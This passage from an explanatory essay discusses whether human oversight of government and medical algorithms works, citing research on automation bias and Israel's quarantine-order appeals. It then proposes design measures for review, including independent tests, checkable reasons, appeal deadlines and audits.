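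The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or sensor signals, or software that advises patients directly, so the FDA still regulates automated insulin delivery. Exempt software must allow a doctor to check its recommendations, but the trials of automation bias suggest that many doctors would not notice a wrong one.

### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He cites research showing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, such as noticing a wrong prediction. In his view, the policies still make flawed systems seem safe, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected,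 and front-line staff get the blame for errors instead of the officials who chose the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the case and approve or reject it.

Later writers mostly accept his evidence but are more hopeful about oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He would design oversight to account for this, using principles that democratic theory applies to unreliable officials, such as justifying decisions and making them open to challenge. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list what an overseer needs, including the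 power to intervene and access to the relevant facts. In their view, oversight fails without these conditions, which is a reason to provide them.

Green also accepts oversight that an agency has shown to work, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often that will happen. The experiments support Green's doubts about routine approval, where a person sees an output and has to notice what is wrong with it. They provide much less information about appeals, which involve someone with new evidence and a strong reason to use it.

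Israel's experience supports parts of both arguments. Appeals released many people whom no official would otherwise have noticed. But they could not make phone locations more precise, and they put the burden of correcting the government's mistakes on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Designing a review that works

An independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test to check a suspicious glucose reading, is the most valuable thing an agency can give a reviewer. If location data match a patient with another person, a contact tracer could ask the patient which bus they took, then ask the other person the same question. Without independent evidence, a reviewer can only guess, so offering a test may be better than ordering quarantine.

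Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the system's, at least where there is time. The evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive. In Xu's study, physicians deferred less when they answered first, but in Everett's trial, doctors benefited from AI advice whether they saw it before or after making their own judgement. Answering first also takes longer, so it suits decisions with serious consequences better than a list of several hundred alerts.

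A decision should come with a reason that the person can check. A reason such as "near a patient between 11 and 12 on Sunday" can be compared with a diary, and the lawyer could dispute his order because the message included a time. Too much detail could identify the patient, but an hour and a neighbourhood would often be enough. The finding that explanations do little to help doctors spot errors applies less here, because a fluent argument for a diagnosis gives the reader little to compare it with.

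Appeals need a deadline, and the rules have to specify what happens if the agency misses it. Israel's 24-hour limit was short enough to spare a wrongly quarantined person most of the quarantine. If missing the deadline has no consequences, an overloaded ministry has little reason to hire staff. Letting orders lapse after 24 hours without an answer would give it a reason to, but would also release some people who are infected. A compromise would be to release people after a missed deadline only if they test negative.

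The agency also has to match the number of decisions to the number of reviewers. If it can handle 500 appeals a day and a third of people appeal, it can send about 1,500 orders a day. If it needs to contact more people than that, it could send advice instead of orders to those with the weakest evidence against them.

Finally, someone has to check the reviewers and the decisions that nobody disputes. Adding known errors to a reviewer's queue shows how many the reviewer catches. Checking a random sample of decisions shows how often the system is wrong, which can't be determined from the number of successful appeals. In July 2020, interviews with 400 randomly chosen recipients of quarantine orders could have estimated the share of wrong orders to within about five percentage points, provided that the interviewers could establish where people had been. The ministry was receiving about eight times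 that many appeals every day.
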